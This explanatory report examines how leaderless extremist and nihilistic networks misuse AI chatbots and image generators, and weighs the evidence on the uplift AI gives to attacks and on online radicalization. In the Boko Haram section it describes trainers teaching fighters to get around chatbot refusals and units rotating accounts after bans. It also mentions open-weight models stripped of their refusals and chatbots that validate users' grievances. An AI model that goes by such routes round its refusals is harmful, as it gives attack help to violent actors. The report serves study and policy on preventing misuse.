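# Governing AI misuse by loose networks of sympathizers

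## What a loose sympathizer network is

A loose sympathizer network is a set of people who share a cause, a subculture or an admiration for violence but have no membership, command or common funds. Most of them never meet in person. Those who find each other do so on social media, in chat servers and in online games. Anyone among them who plans an attack or makes propaganda decides to do it themselves, and so is a self-directed user, however much other people online inspired them.

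By contrast, Islamic State at its height in the mid-2010s had recruits and commanders, held money and territory, and issued statements through its own news agency. States built much of modern counter-terrorism around groups of this kind. Police arrest the leaders, banks freeze the funds, online platforms search for the logo, and governments put the name on a list. Each of these measures depends on a feature that a loose network often lacks.

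Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. A person with no group behind them can ask a chatbot for advice that a recruit would once have sought from an older member, and can generate videos that once took a media team. The levers that companies, governments and civil society groups can use to reduce this misuse include refusals built into AI models, reports to the police, account removal, terrorism law, limits on distribution and communication that steers people towards help. Several of these were developed to fight organizations. How well they work against a loose network depends on what remains to target, which varies a good deal between networks.

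### From leaderless resistance to post-organisational extremism

The idea is older than the web. Louis Beam was a Ku Klux Klansman and later a neo-Nazi. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors antisemitism and extremism, profiles him in *Extremism in America* (1999) as the first important advocate of "lone wolf" activism. Beam (1992) argued in *Leaderless Resistance*, an essay he had written in 1983, that one informer near the top of a pyramid-shaped organization can expose everyone below. Communists had avoided this by using secret cells whose members did not know the other cells. But those cells needed central direction, money and outside support, and Beam admitted that his own movement had none of these.

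So Beam proposed dropping the centre altogether. His "phantom cells", some of them a single person, would report to no headquarters and receive no orders. He thought they would still act together because people with the same outlook who followed the same news would react in similar ways, or would "take their cue from others who precede them". He took the idea from Ulius Louis Amoss, an intelligence officer who first wrote about it in 1962 with a Communist takeover in mind. Beam didn't claim that the scheme was ideal, only that it was the option left after the others had failed.

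Jihadists arrived at a similar idea. Abu Musab al-Suri, a strategist with links to al-Qaeda, developed it, while the phrase "leaderless jihad" comes from the scholar Marc Sageman, according to *The challenge of post-organisational violent extremism and terrorism* (2021), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. Earlier, in 2004, Sageman had seen the internet as a minor cause of radicalization and held that people radicalized through friendships and face-to-face groups, according to Neumann's *The New Grey Zone* (2026).

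The current term is "post-organisational" extremism. Davey, Comerford and colleagues (2021) use it in *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* for cases where the influence or direction of any particular group is loose or unclear. They had in mind attackers in New Zealand, the United States, Germany and Norway who arranged their own logistics and had little or nothing to do with a banned group, but who drew on a culture they shared with others online.

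Neumann writes that lone actors have carried out the dominant share of terrorist attacks in Europe since the late 2010s, and practically all the major completed attacks in the European Union for several years in the 2020s. They tend to use knives or vehicles and on average kill fewer people than organized cells do. He gives two reasons why lone actors predominate. Police pressure made it dangerous to belong to a group, an argument Beam made from the extremists' side. The internet also made groups unnecessary, because people could find indoctrination and practical guidance online.

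Beam relied on a common philosophy to keep scattered people working toward the same goals, but that part of his scheme has not lasted. In Neumann's account, recent attackers draw their motives from pieces of different ideologies, mixed with personal grievances and, often, psychological problems. They have no organization to correct their beliefs, and some of the newer networks have hardly any doctrine.

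### Islamic State supporters, Terrorgram and the nihilistic subcultures

Unofficial supporters of Islamic State are the closest to a real organization. After the death of the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in October 2019, ISD researchers found supporters sharing links to a two-terabyte online archive, which became known as the Caliphate Cache. Davey and colleagues describe a fairly complete set of official Islamic State material in it, along with much other material, including older works of strategy and theology by writers outside the group, religious songs, poetry, and folders that individual users had compiled. One folder held the output of 53 unofficial outlets, each with its own branding. Whether that output counts as group material depends on how one defines a group.

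Far-right accelerationists, who want violence to hasten the collapse of society, have no parent body of that sort. Their best-known network is Terrorgram, a cluster of channels on the messaging service Telegram. Davey and colleagues collected over a million messages sent in 208 channels between 2016 and 2020. They found manuals, attackers' manifestos and videos from small neo-Nazi groups such as Atomwaffen Division. The largest category, though, consisted of memes, music, old photographs, and classical art with slogans on top. This material was nonviolent and was not made by any group. A picture like that means very little unless one sees the channel it was posted in. Some of the Terrorgram material turned up in the case of a British teenager who was preparing an attack and belonged to no banned organization.

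The nihilistic subcultures have no political programme. ISD's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) defines nihilistic violence as violence that lacks an ideological motive and springs from a hatred of humanity. Neumann dislikes the label. He argues that "nihilistic terrorism" contradicts itself if terrorism means politically motivated violence, and that many of these attackers do use fragments of political ideas. His point is fair as it applies to the law and to individual motives, but for anyone trying to intervene, it is more pressing to distinguish 764 from the True Crime Community, two networks that are often mentioned together.

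764 is part of The Com, a larger group of online cells that engage in cybercrime, extortion and violence. 764's members befriend children in games and on social media, extort sexual images from them and push them to hurt themselves or others. ISD's *The online landscape of subcultures of nihilistic violence* (2026) classes 764 as an organized network because its individual groups require anyone who wants to join to commit an act of violence, property destruction or extortion, and require further proof of loyalty for access to the most sensitive chats. But Daviess (2026), in *764 and The Com*, an explainer for schools and caregivers, says that none of these networks is a formal entity. Some have no clear leader, others have anonymous leaders who come and go, and the cells mostly work independently under a brand they have adopted.

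The True Crime Community, or TCC, is a fandom. Millions of people enjoy true-crime podcasts, but researchers mostly use the name for the fringe that admires the killers. These fans draw the killers, write stories about them, copy their clothes and study their lives. *True Crime Community*, a 2026 article in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, sorts the milieu into three tiers: the mainstream audience, the fans, and small closed chats that overlap with extremist circles. People can move easily from one tier to the next, though only a small subset ever turns to violence. Most of those who introduced themselves under the TCC tag on the blogging site Tumblr in late 2025 said they were under 18, many of them between 13 and 16.

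TCC fans rarely call for violence outright. ISD's *Memetic violence* (2025) notes that many even beg others not to attack, partly because they fear bans and police attention. But the fandom gives attackers a guaranteed audience. A 15-year-old who killed two people at a school in Wisconsin in December 2024 had been active in its forums. A month later, one of her online associates, who had praised her in his journals, attacked a school in Nashville. In August 2025, another attacker wrote her name on his rifle. Nobody ordered these attacks. The pattern is close to what Beam described, except that it lacks a shared cause.

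### How much violence the nihilistic networks account for

Counts of TCC violence differ because a fandom has no membership list and each research team uses different criteria. The broadest count comes from *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026), by PERIL, an American research lab on extremism. It covers 214 incidents of nihilistic violent extremism between May 2014 and 21 August 2026, including threats and child exploitation as well as attacks. PERIL links 47 of these to the TCC, of which 16 were completed attacks and 19 were failed or foiled plots. The yearly number of TCC-linked incidents rose from six in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and had already reached 16 by late August 2026.

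ISD counts only attacks and disrupted plots. As of April 2026, it knew of at least nine attacks and 16 plots since the start of 2024. By November, CBS News' *Inside the TCC, an online community that idolizes mass shooters* reported 12 attacks in the United States in three years.

TCC-linked attacks outside the United States rose from three in August to October 2025 to at least 22, across 15 countries, in the same months of 2026, according to ISD's *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, published in December 2026. ISD sees no apparent increase inside the United States. Some of the rise may come from analysts and police looking harder at foreign cases, but that probably doesn't explain all of a sevenfold increase in one year.

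PERIL's data also support the view that the two networks are separate. Of the 47 TCC-linked incidents, 25 have no affiliation and only eight involve 764. By contrast, 764 appears in 94 of the 120 incidents that involve gore, meaning footage of real death and injury. The 21 incidents with ties to both the TCC and gore were disproportionately deadly, making up a tenth of all incidents but 28 percent of the deaths.

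### Which assumptions fail and which survive

Organization-based counter-terrorism assumes leaders, funds, logos and members. The networks differ in how much of each they have.

| What there is to act on | Islamic State supporters | Terrorgram | 764 | True Crime Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders to arrest | In the parent group only | A small core | Some, but others replace them | None |
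| Funds to freeze | In the parent group only | No known common fund | No known common fund | None |
| Logos to detect | Often, including unofficial ones | On part of the material | Yes, but outsiders can borrow them | A shared style instead |
| Members to list | Few among the supporters | The core only | Some, behind many false accounts | None |

An arrest at the top disables a group whose members wait for orders, but 764 continued after losing its founder. A Texan teenager started it on the chat service Discord in January 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to up to 80 years in prison. PERIL's yearly figures imply that at least 74 of the 94 gore incidents tied to 764 date from 2024 or later. More police attention surely inflates the later years, and nobody knows what the network would have done had its founder stayed free. Terrorgram also had a core to arrest, and American authorities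 arrested central members of the so-called Terrorgram Collective in September 2024, but the people who only read and reposted in the channels were never their subordinates. With jihadist material, even death changes little. The preacher Anwar al-Awlaki died in 2011, and Davey and colleagues still found his lectures popular among convicted British Islamists. The TCC's most admired figures are dead or already in prison.

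Money is the category that applies least to these networks. Sanctions can still hurt Islamic State itself, but a supporter who edits videos at home doesn't use its funds, and an attack with a kitchen knife needs no outside funding.

Logos matter because of how platforms share information. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one company recognize a file another has already identified. The database began in 2017 with material from groups and individuals on the United Nations sanctions list, according to GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*. GIFCT widened it after the Christchurch attack of 2019 to include violent content that attackers produce themselves, and extended it again following a review in 2021. In GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), the criteria based on behaviour rather than on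 a list still require a recognizable violent extremist identifier. Material from Islamic State supporters often meets that test because they like to brand their work, but a captioned photograph from Terrorgram may well not. In The Com, where cells adopt each other's brands, a logo is weak evidence of who made a video. TCC fans recognize each other by a haircut, a T-shirt or a pose in a school bathroom, which outsiders would not see as emblems.

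A more basic problem with lists of members is that it is often unclear what belonging would mean. ADL's *True Crime Community (TCC)* counts 56 perpetrators and alleged perpetrators but leaves out the two who attacked a mosque in San Diego in May 2026, who knew the subculture and apparently engaged with its content but did not identify as members. The Southport attacker, who killed three girls at a dance class in England in 2024, is even harder to classify. Daviess mentions the stabbings among incidents associated with No Lives Matter, a 764 splinter group, while ISD places him among individuals who moved near such communities without being part of one. If specialists can't agree on a famous attacker's affiliation after the fact, a platform has little chance of determining an anonymous account's affiliation beforehand. 764 does have people who could be called members, but some of them maintain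 dozens or even hundreds of false identities.

A network without a leader can still depend heavily on a few places and a few industrious people. Islamic State supporters kept the work of 53 outlets in one archive. In the TCC, according to *True Crime Community*, the middle tier of fans produces the bulk of the posts under its hashtags, and regulars know each other by username and give status to whoever makes the best analyses or the most striking edits. These networks also favour certain services. The TCC is strongest on Tumblr, TikTok, Discord, Telegram and the image-sharing site Pinterest, and *TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom* (2026), from the advocacy group Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), describes a migration from Tumblr towards TikTok. 764 looks for victims on large public platforms and then moves them to Discord or Telegram. A few companies can therefore see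 much of the activity. But few of these services are chokepoints, meaning services that many users depend on and few can replace, because 764 sets up backup channels in advance and TCC fans regroup after bans.

ISD concludes that platforms should stop looking for new "dangerous organisations" and respond to harmful behaviour, whoever is behind it. This advice suits the TCC very well, but it seems a little too sweeping for 764, which some governments have since listed as terrorist. 764's entry tests, gated rooms and standby channels are typical of an organization, and investigators know how to use them.

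### Who can see and stop the use of an AI model

An AI company can act on what a user does without knowing what group the user belongs to, an advantage over anyone who works from lists. But it can only act on use it can see, which depends on where the model runs.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a finished service that people use through a website or an app. The company's servers process their messages, so the company can keep a record of the conversation even if it doesn't know the user's real name. It can also run automatic filters, refuse a request, close the account and, in a grave case, go to the police, though someone it has banned can try again under another name.

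The chatbot uses a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet. Other firms can build products on it too, so people playing a game or using a homework app may be talking to a hosted model without realizing it. In these cases, the host can see the requests and which business sent them, but often not who is using the app. The app's maker knows its customer but may never look at the text. Either company can stop the use, though the host's bluntest option is to cut off the whole app. How long each keeps records depends on contracts and settings.

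With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model answers. If a third company hosts the model, it can see much the same things as any other host. If a person runs it on their own computer, nobody else sees the conversation. The developer has no account to close and can't take the file back. The user can also alter the model until it no longer refuses anything, which makes it a stripped model. Other people may still notice the download, or what the user later posts, buys or tells a friend. Small open-weight models run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest need expensive hardware, so many people who use the large ones still go through a host.

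## What AI has added to attacks and propaganda so far

When a chatbot refuses questions that could help a bomb-maker, it also turns away chemistry students, and a mistaken report can send the police to an innocent person's home. These harms are justified only where AI gives people help they could not easily have found elsewhere, which researchers call uplift. To judge uplift, one has to ask what the same person would have done without AI. The answer differs among four uses: making propaganda, seeking instructions, planning an attack, and talking to a chatbot that confirms a grievance.

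The counterfactual test compares what happened with what the person would have done without the chatbot. They might have found much the same answer through a search engine, needed more time, made more mistakes, settled for a cruder attack, or given up. Nobody can rerun events without the chatbot, so the test never gives proof, but chat logs and court files help. They may show whether the person had already decided to attack, whether they acted on the answers, and whether a few minutes of searching would have turned up the same information.

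### Propaganda

These networks had plenty of propaganda before AI, such as the memes and captioned pictures in Terrorgram channels. Without image generators, people would have kept making such things, but more slowly, and fewer would have had the skill to do it.

Islamic State's supporters started using AI before its official media did. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* dates the first experiments to about 2023. After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, a supporter posted an AI-generated news bulletin about it on the group's own chat server. Other supporters then argued over whether believers may use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on images of living beings.

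Islamic State's own guidance on AI came later and was shallow. In June 2025 the magazine of its Khorasan branch declared using AI a personal duty of every Muslim, but the publisher soon retracted the declaration as a mistake. The next issue suggested using chatbots, among other things, to come up with ideas for a modest fashion business.

According to *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), from the European research network VOX-Pol, other milieus have adapted image generators to their own tastes. Jihadists mostly avoid gore and faces and prefer lions, horses and masked fighters, often with religious chants. Right-wing extremists put the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle or in a kebab shop, and typically write the number of his victims across the picture. Some of these images drew many thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. Nihilistic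 communities make crude memes. Filters that search for violence miss much of this material, and matching it against a database of known files doesn't work either, because every new picture is a new file.

AI also makes propaganda faster. Less than three hours after the Southport murders in July 2024, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated picture of knife-wielding men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, next to a crying child. The picture received around 900,000 views, according to *Technology evolves the tactics*, from CREST, a British centre for security research. An anti-immigration Facebook group advertised a rally with an AI-generated image of a large crowd. A designer could have made either picture without AI, though perhaps not within three hours, and Europe Invasion could have used an old photograph instead. The view count doesn't show that the picture persuaded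 anyone, or that a cruder one would have done worse.

Evidence of a larger effect is hard to find. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025), a security consultant and former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, saw little sign of a surge in extremist material, of new audiences or of a stronger response. Wells notes that the AI newsreader of 2024 never became an established format. On X, AI-generated content appeared in only about 2 percent of posts by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. The latest video generators came out after that, so the share may well be higher now. But more propaganda doesn't necessarily attract more readers, since everyone else can also produce more and people's attention is limited.

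### Two counts of plots that involved AI

AI's contribution to attacks is harder to assess because security agencies seldom publish what suspects asked chatbots. But two organizations have counted the public cases.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published the narrower count in October 2026. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The analysis covers twelve, but the difference is too small to matter. ICCT included only operational use, meaning that AI played some part in preparing violence. This makes the count more useful than most, because it excludes propaganda, which is the most common use and the furthest from an actual attack.

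Operational use is a broad category, however. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, lists planning, surveillance and visualization. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court files increasingly contain chats in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions, ideological validation or justifications of an attack. In other cases the public knows almost nothing. When Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning. The details remain secret, so the alleged use could be anything from drawing up a timetable to designing a weapon.

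ICCT chose its cases because they involved AI, so the cases can't show whether plotters who use chatbots get further than plotters who don't. They also include only what police, courts and journalists have made public, so the true number of cases is surely higher.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps online platforms deal with terrorist material, has a broader count. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and "linked to" more than 70 deaths. The count covers mass violence as well as terrorism and isn't restricted to Europe and North America, so it doesn't conflict with ICCT's smaller number. It also covers groups as well as lone users. One case is the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy,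 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion.

The use of AI in a case doesn't mean that AI made the act possible, since a suspect may have used a chatbot for something that made no difference. The man suspected of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in California had ChatGPT generate pictures of burning cities, and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Prosecutors may find such chats very useful as evidence of a state of mind, but the chats don't show that he needed help to light a fire.

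A second problem is that hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. If half of a country's young people use them to look things up, about half of its young attackers will have done so too, even if no answer helped them. As chatbots replace search engines, this share will rise, and so will the number of cases in any tracker, whether or not AI adds anything to the attacks.

Similar caution applies to the 70 deaths. AI's contribution to a death toll is the difference between that toll and the one the attacker would have caused without AI. In a particular case, that could be none of the deaths or all of them, and a tracker can't show which.

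Known AI use remains the exception in terrorist attacks. In 2025, EU countries reported 45 attacks, about half of which failed or were foiled, and 486 arrests (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, Associated Press). Even if all of ICCT's eleven plots had happened in the EU that year, they would have made up only about a quarter of the attacks. The comparison is rough because Europol, the EU's police agency, keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence, some of which ICCT's wider category of extremist plots may include. Nobody knows, either, how many of the other attackers used a chatbot without it becoming public.

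### Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York

On 1 January 2025 a US Army Special Forces soldier died by suicide in a truck that exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT in planning the explosion, partly to look up practical information. The case became famous because it was among the first of its kind, but it is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, since a soldier with his training and a search engine could probably have managed without ChatGPT.

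In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. He had used AI to prepare for the attack and had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. He wrote in it that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and gave no political motive. Cook reports allegations that he sent the manifesto to several WhatsApp groups, filmed the stabbings with Snapchat and asked online for someone to save the footage until he was free again.

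A pupil with a knife needs little help to attack people he sees every day, so AI probably contributed more to the boy's manifesto than to the stabbing. People have long written manifestos without AI, but a manifesto may matter a good deal in a subculture that rewards attackers with attention. If the chatbot made it easier for him to picture himself as an author with readers, it may have strengthened his motive without making him any more capable of the attack. There isn't enough public information to tell whether it did.

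The New York case of June 2025 looks more like someone asking AI for instructions. Police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he told them he had "used AI" to help make it. Some uplift is plausible here, because building a bomb takes more know-how than using a knife. But the evidence for AI's role is the suspect's own statement, and nobody has shown that he couldn't have followed an ordinary online guide instead.

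Wells examined these three cases and concluded that AI had provided nothing that would have been difficult to get by other means. He also doubted whether at least two of them were terrorism. That distinction matters to a prosecutor but much less to an AI company, which would want to prevent a stabbing whether or not it legally counts as terrorism.

### Why an answer can be worth more to someone acting alone

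A member of an organization can ask a more experienced member for help. Islamic State once offered such help to outsiders through "virtual planners" in conflict zones, who found people on social media and urged them to attack. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers have to some extent moved to ChatGPT and similar tools for this support, although he doesn't think AI has replaced the humans.

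A chatbot gives new help to a school-shooting fan who has nobody to ask, but for someone who would otherwise have had a virtual planner, it is a substitute, and perhaps a poor one. This difference is the strongest reason to take seriously the view of Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. Hall wrote that a chatbot could remove the need for instruction manuals or a specialist contact. He expected the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and more relevant to lone attackers than to organized groups, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*.

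A small gain can still be decisive for someone with little skill or patience. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that AI changes how quickly, easily and completely they find it. He thinks a conversational coach is far more worrying than a manual. He has a point, because a reader who gets stuck on a manual has to work out the problem or ask a stranger in a forum, who might be a police officer or might raise the alarm. A chatbot user can ask again without that risk, although the company that hosts the model may see the conversation.

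Coaching has limits too. Broekaert and Clarke draw on earlier research that separates knowledge a person can write down from knowledge that comes only with practice. Islamic State's car bombs in Iraq got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of the engineers who knew how to build them had died. Advice from a chatbot could not have replaced all of their experience. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and found usable help in about a third of the responses, but the tests did not measure what a beginner could do with that help.

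How much AI adds therefore depends on the weapon. It adds close to nothing to stabbing someone, and potentially much more to building a device. Ordinary planning, such as choosing a time, learning a building's layout or anticipating security, falls in between. Attackers could usually do this with a search engine and some thought, but a chatbot saves them time, which leaves parents, friends and police less time to notice.

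### Chatbots that confirm a grievance

The fourth use is companionship rather than expertise, and it may begin before a person has any plan for an attack. On Christmas Day 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend.

Hall worried about "a closed loop of terrorist radicalisation" for lonely and unhappy people who have nobody to contradict them. He added that even a model without safeguards responds largely to what the user asks. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that counters online threats, expresses a similar view in DW. She sees no clear evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists, but thinks it can shorten a person's path to violence by validating grievances and encouraging beliefs they already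 hold.

It is especially hard to say what would have happened without AI in these cases, because the user might have talked to someone else or to no one. A teenager may be worse off with an agreeable chatbot than with a patient teacher, but better off with almost any chatbot on the market than in a 764 chat. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Christchurch Call Foundation's trial of 11 chatbots. Such tests can show how a model responds to an angry user, but not whom that user would otherwise have turned to. The chats may still be valuable as a warning, which is the issue in the dispute over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

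### How well the sceptics' case has held up

In September 2025 Wells called extremists' adoption of AI "largely ad hoc and experimental". He contrasted them with organized criminals, who were already using AI for fraud, fake identity documents and images of child sexual abuse. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill did not convincingly explain the gap. He thought extremists might have tried AI and found little benefit, and suggested that those in the regions worst affected by terrorism were doing well enough with their existing methods.

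Hall went further in his report, calling terrorists' use of generative AI "purely theoretical" at that point. He also suggested that the absence of AI-enabled attacks might mean the issue was overblown.

The problem is no longer theoretical. By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had its 30 cases, and *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reported that extremists of several kinds were using AI for translation, propaganda and attack planning. But Neves, who is also at Moonshot, still attributes the most sophisticated and scalable harms to cybercriminals, so that part of Wells's comparison stands. Wells also predicted that chatbots would appear in more investigations simply because more people use them, so the rise in cases does not refute him.

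His claim that AI has provided no clear new capability has held up best, at least for attackers in Europe and North America. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI but does not expect AI to cause many more attacks. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to terrorism gradually rather than transform it overnight. Broekaert and Clarke find that AI makes the worst imaginable scenarios more severe but likely scenarios only moderately more severe, though small gains can add up.

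*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and also found a threat that was persistent "rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports and all three cases above date from 2025, so they provide little evidence of what a beginner could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Boko Haram, an organization that teaches AI use

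The most serious challenge to the slow-adoption argument comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist insurgency Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that her interviewees said both major factions used AI before, during and after operations, and that they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

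Foreign operatives with links to Islamic State came to the camps of one faction between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. They brought laptops, helped set up accounts and taught ways to get around chatbots' refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions then created specialist units, which questioned the chatbots, passed advice up the chain of command and managed paid accounts on several services. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to send their questions upwards.

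Much of this happened while Wells was describing adoption as slow. Researchers who follow extremists online see the propaganda that groups choose to publish, and could hardly have noticed a projector in a training camp. Adoption therefore seemed slow partly because of where researchers were looking. Boko Haram's case is also evidence against Wells's suggestion that groups in the worst-affected regions saw little need to change.

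The interviews are weaker evidence of uplift. Former members said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and that they had learned from it that a small, coordinated unit can do better than 200 men. These are recollections, and Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some advice failed badly. One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

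Boko Haram could absorb such losses and try again, which a person acting alone usually can't do. It had trainers to consult when a chatbot refused, spare accounts for when a company blocked one, and fighters to test the advice. Loose networks provide a small part of this support. Moonshot's researchers have seen extremists on messaging channels share prompts and links to conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Self-directed users who find those channels can pick up some of the training there, but many never look for them. A refusal may still stop a teenager who has nobody to ask, even though Boko Haram's specialists treated refusals as a nuisance.

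## What research on online radicalization shows about where to intervene

By the time a teenager asks a chatbot how to carry out an attack, he has often spent months with violent material, found other people who admire it and told somebody what he thinks. Someone could have intervened at any of these points, but each type of intervention depends on an assumption. Removing propaganda prevents violence only if seeing it makes people more violent, and searching platforms for dangerous users works only if those users post differently from everyone else. Researchers were testing these assumptions long before ChatGPT, with mixed results.

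Radicalization means coming to support or commit violence for a cause. Researchers measure attitudes and actions separately because so few people with radical views ever act on them violently. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) puts the share at less than 1 percent.

### What exposure to extremist material does

A year later Wolfowicz led a second review, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022), which pooled 53 studies from 2002 to 2020. Both reviews are meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. They report most results as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly.

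Support for political violence had almost no correlation with time spent online (r = 0.05), using Facebook (0.02) or watching television (0.01). It was more strongly correlated with coming across extremist material online (0.24) and actively looking for it (0.22). A correlation of 0.24 means that two things share about 6 percent of their variation (0.24 squared).

Violent behaviour had a correlation of 0.23 with passive exposure to extremist content, such as stumbling on a beheading video, and 0.28 with actively seeking it out. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.12 to 0.33 and 0.21 to 0.36), so the data don't show that active seeking is more strongly linked to violence.

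It is much less clear whether extremist material radicalizes people. People who already favour violence may go looking for it, or another trait could explain both the exposure and the radicalization. Low self-control is a good candidate because it predicts both. Of the 49 observational studies, 45 measured everything at a single point in time and so can't show which came first. In related research on media and aggression, some estimates shrank by as much as half once researchers accounted for personal characteristics.

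Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. Wolfowicz and colleagues found four such experiments, with about 3,200 participants in total. A single exposure raised support for violence by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range (−0.03 to 0.19) includes zero. The estimate was slightly higher, 0.13, for people with an aggressive temperament.

Only one of the four experiments used real extremist propaganda, an Islamic State video of about six minutes. The others used news stories, violent political messages, or clips from action films and reports on protests. The experiments give reason to doubt that one video, or one AI-generated picture, turns an ordinary viewer into a supporter of violence. But they can't show what happens to a 14-year-old who spends every evening for a year in a Telegram channel, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment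 to find out.

### How online exposure compares with other risk factors

The 2021 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues covers 127 studies of life circumstances, personality, beliefs and criminal history in democratic countries. The table compares some of its results for violent behaviour with the two exposure figures from the 2022 review.

| Risk factor | Correlation with violent behaviour (r) | Estimates pooled |
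|---|---|---|
| Earlier imprisonment | 0.63 | 2 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 | 2 |
| Criminal record | 0.35 | 4 |
| Online contact with extremists | 0.31 | 2 |
| Friends who break the law or support violence | 0.30 | 4 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 | 11 |
| Active seeking of extremist material online | 0.28 | 5 |
| Low self-control | 0.28 | 3 |
| Passive exposure to extremist material online | 0.23 | 4 |
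| Mental health problems | 0.16 | 2 |
| Having been bullied | 0.04 | 4 |

Some of these figures rest on only two estimates, and the studies often disagree, so small differences in rank mean little. Still, the factors at the top of the table look like risk factors for ordinary crime. Police and courts hold much of that information, while online platforms and AI companies mainly see attitudes, contacts and exposure. A company that searches for extremist opinions will therefore find many people who hold them, very few of whom will attack anyone.

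According to *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, a summary from the research network that published both reviews, officials often assess risk using factors that lack evidence, and choosing the wrong factors can stigmatize whole communities and so make radicalization more likely.

Both reviews define radicalization as support for, or use of, violence in the name of a cause, which leaves out much of the nihilistic violence associated with the TCC. The participants were also older than many TCC fans, averaging about 29 across the samples in the 2021 review. *Prevalence and Risk and Protective Factors for Radicalization Among School‐Aged Youth*, the plan for a further review, describes research on radicalized young people as "nascent". The table is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that bullying hardly matters in a school shooting.

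### Whether people radicalize on the internet alone

Studies of convicted and identified terrorists mostly contradict the scholar Marc Sageman's 2008 claim that online radicalization had replaced the face-to-face kind. If he were right, interventions on platforms and AI services might be enough.

Herath and Whittaker, in *Online Radicalisation*, examined 231 Islamic State supporters in the United States who were active between 2012 and 2020. Using court documents, published case studies and news reports, they statistically sorted the cases by similarity into four groups. People in the first group, most of whom plotted with others, had many contacts with fellow supporters both online and offline. The second group relied more on online contacts. The third had mainly offline contacts but still planned on the internet, and the fourth had little contact with fellow supporters online or offline.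 Very few of the 231 used only the internet or avoided it completely.

Whittaker's earlier analysis of the same people found that 92 percent had used the internet in some way. Those who talked to fellow supporters or planned online were significantly more likely to do so offline too. Herath and Whittaker also cite a study of 137 convicted French jihadists that found no evidence of anyone radicalizing entirely online. Winter, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Extremism*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that radicalization "rarely, if ever" happens only on the internet.

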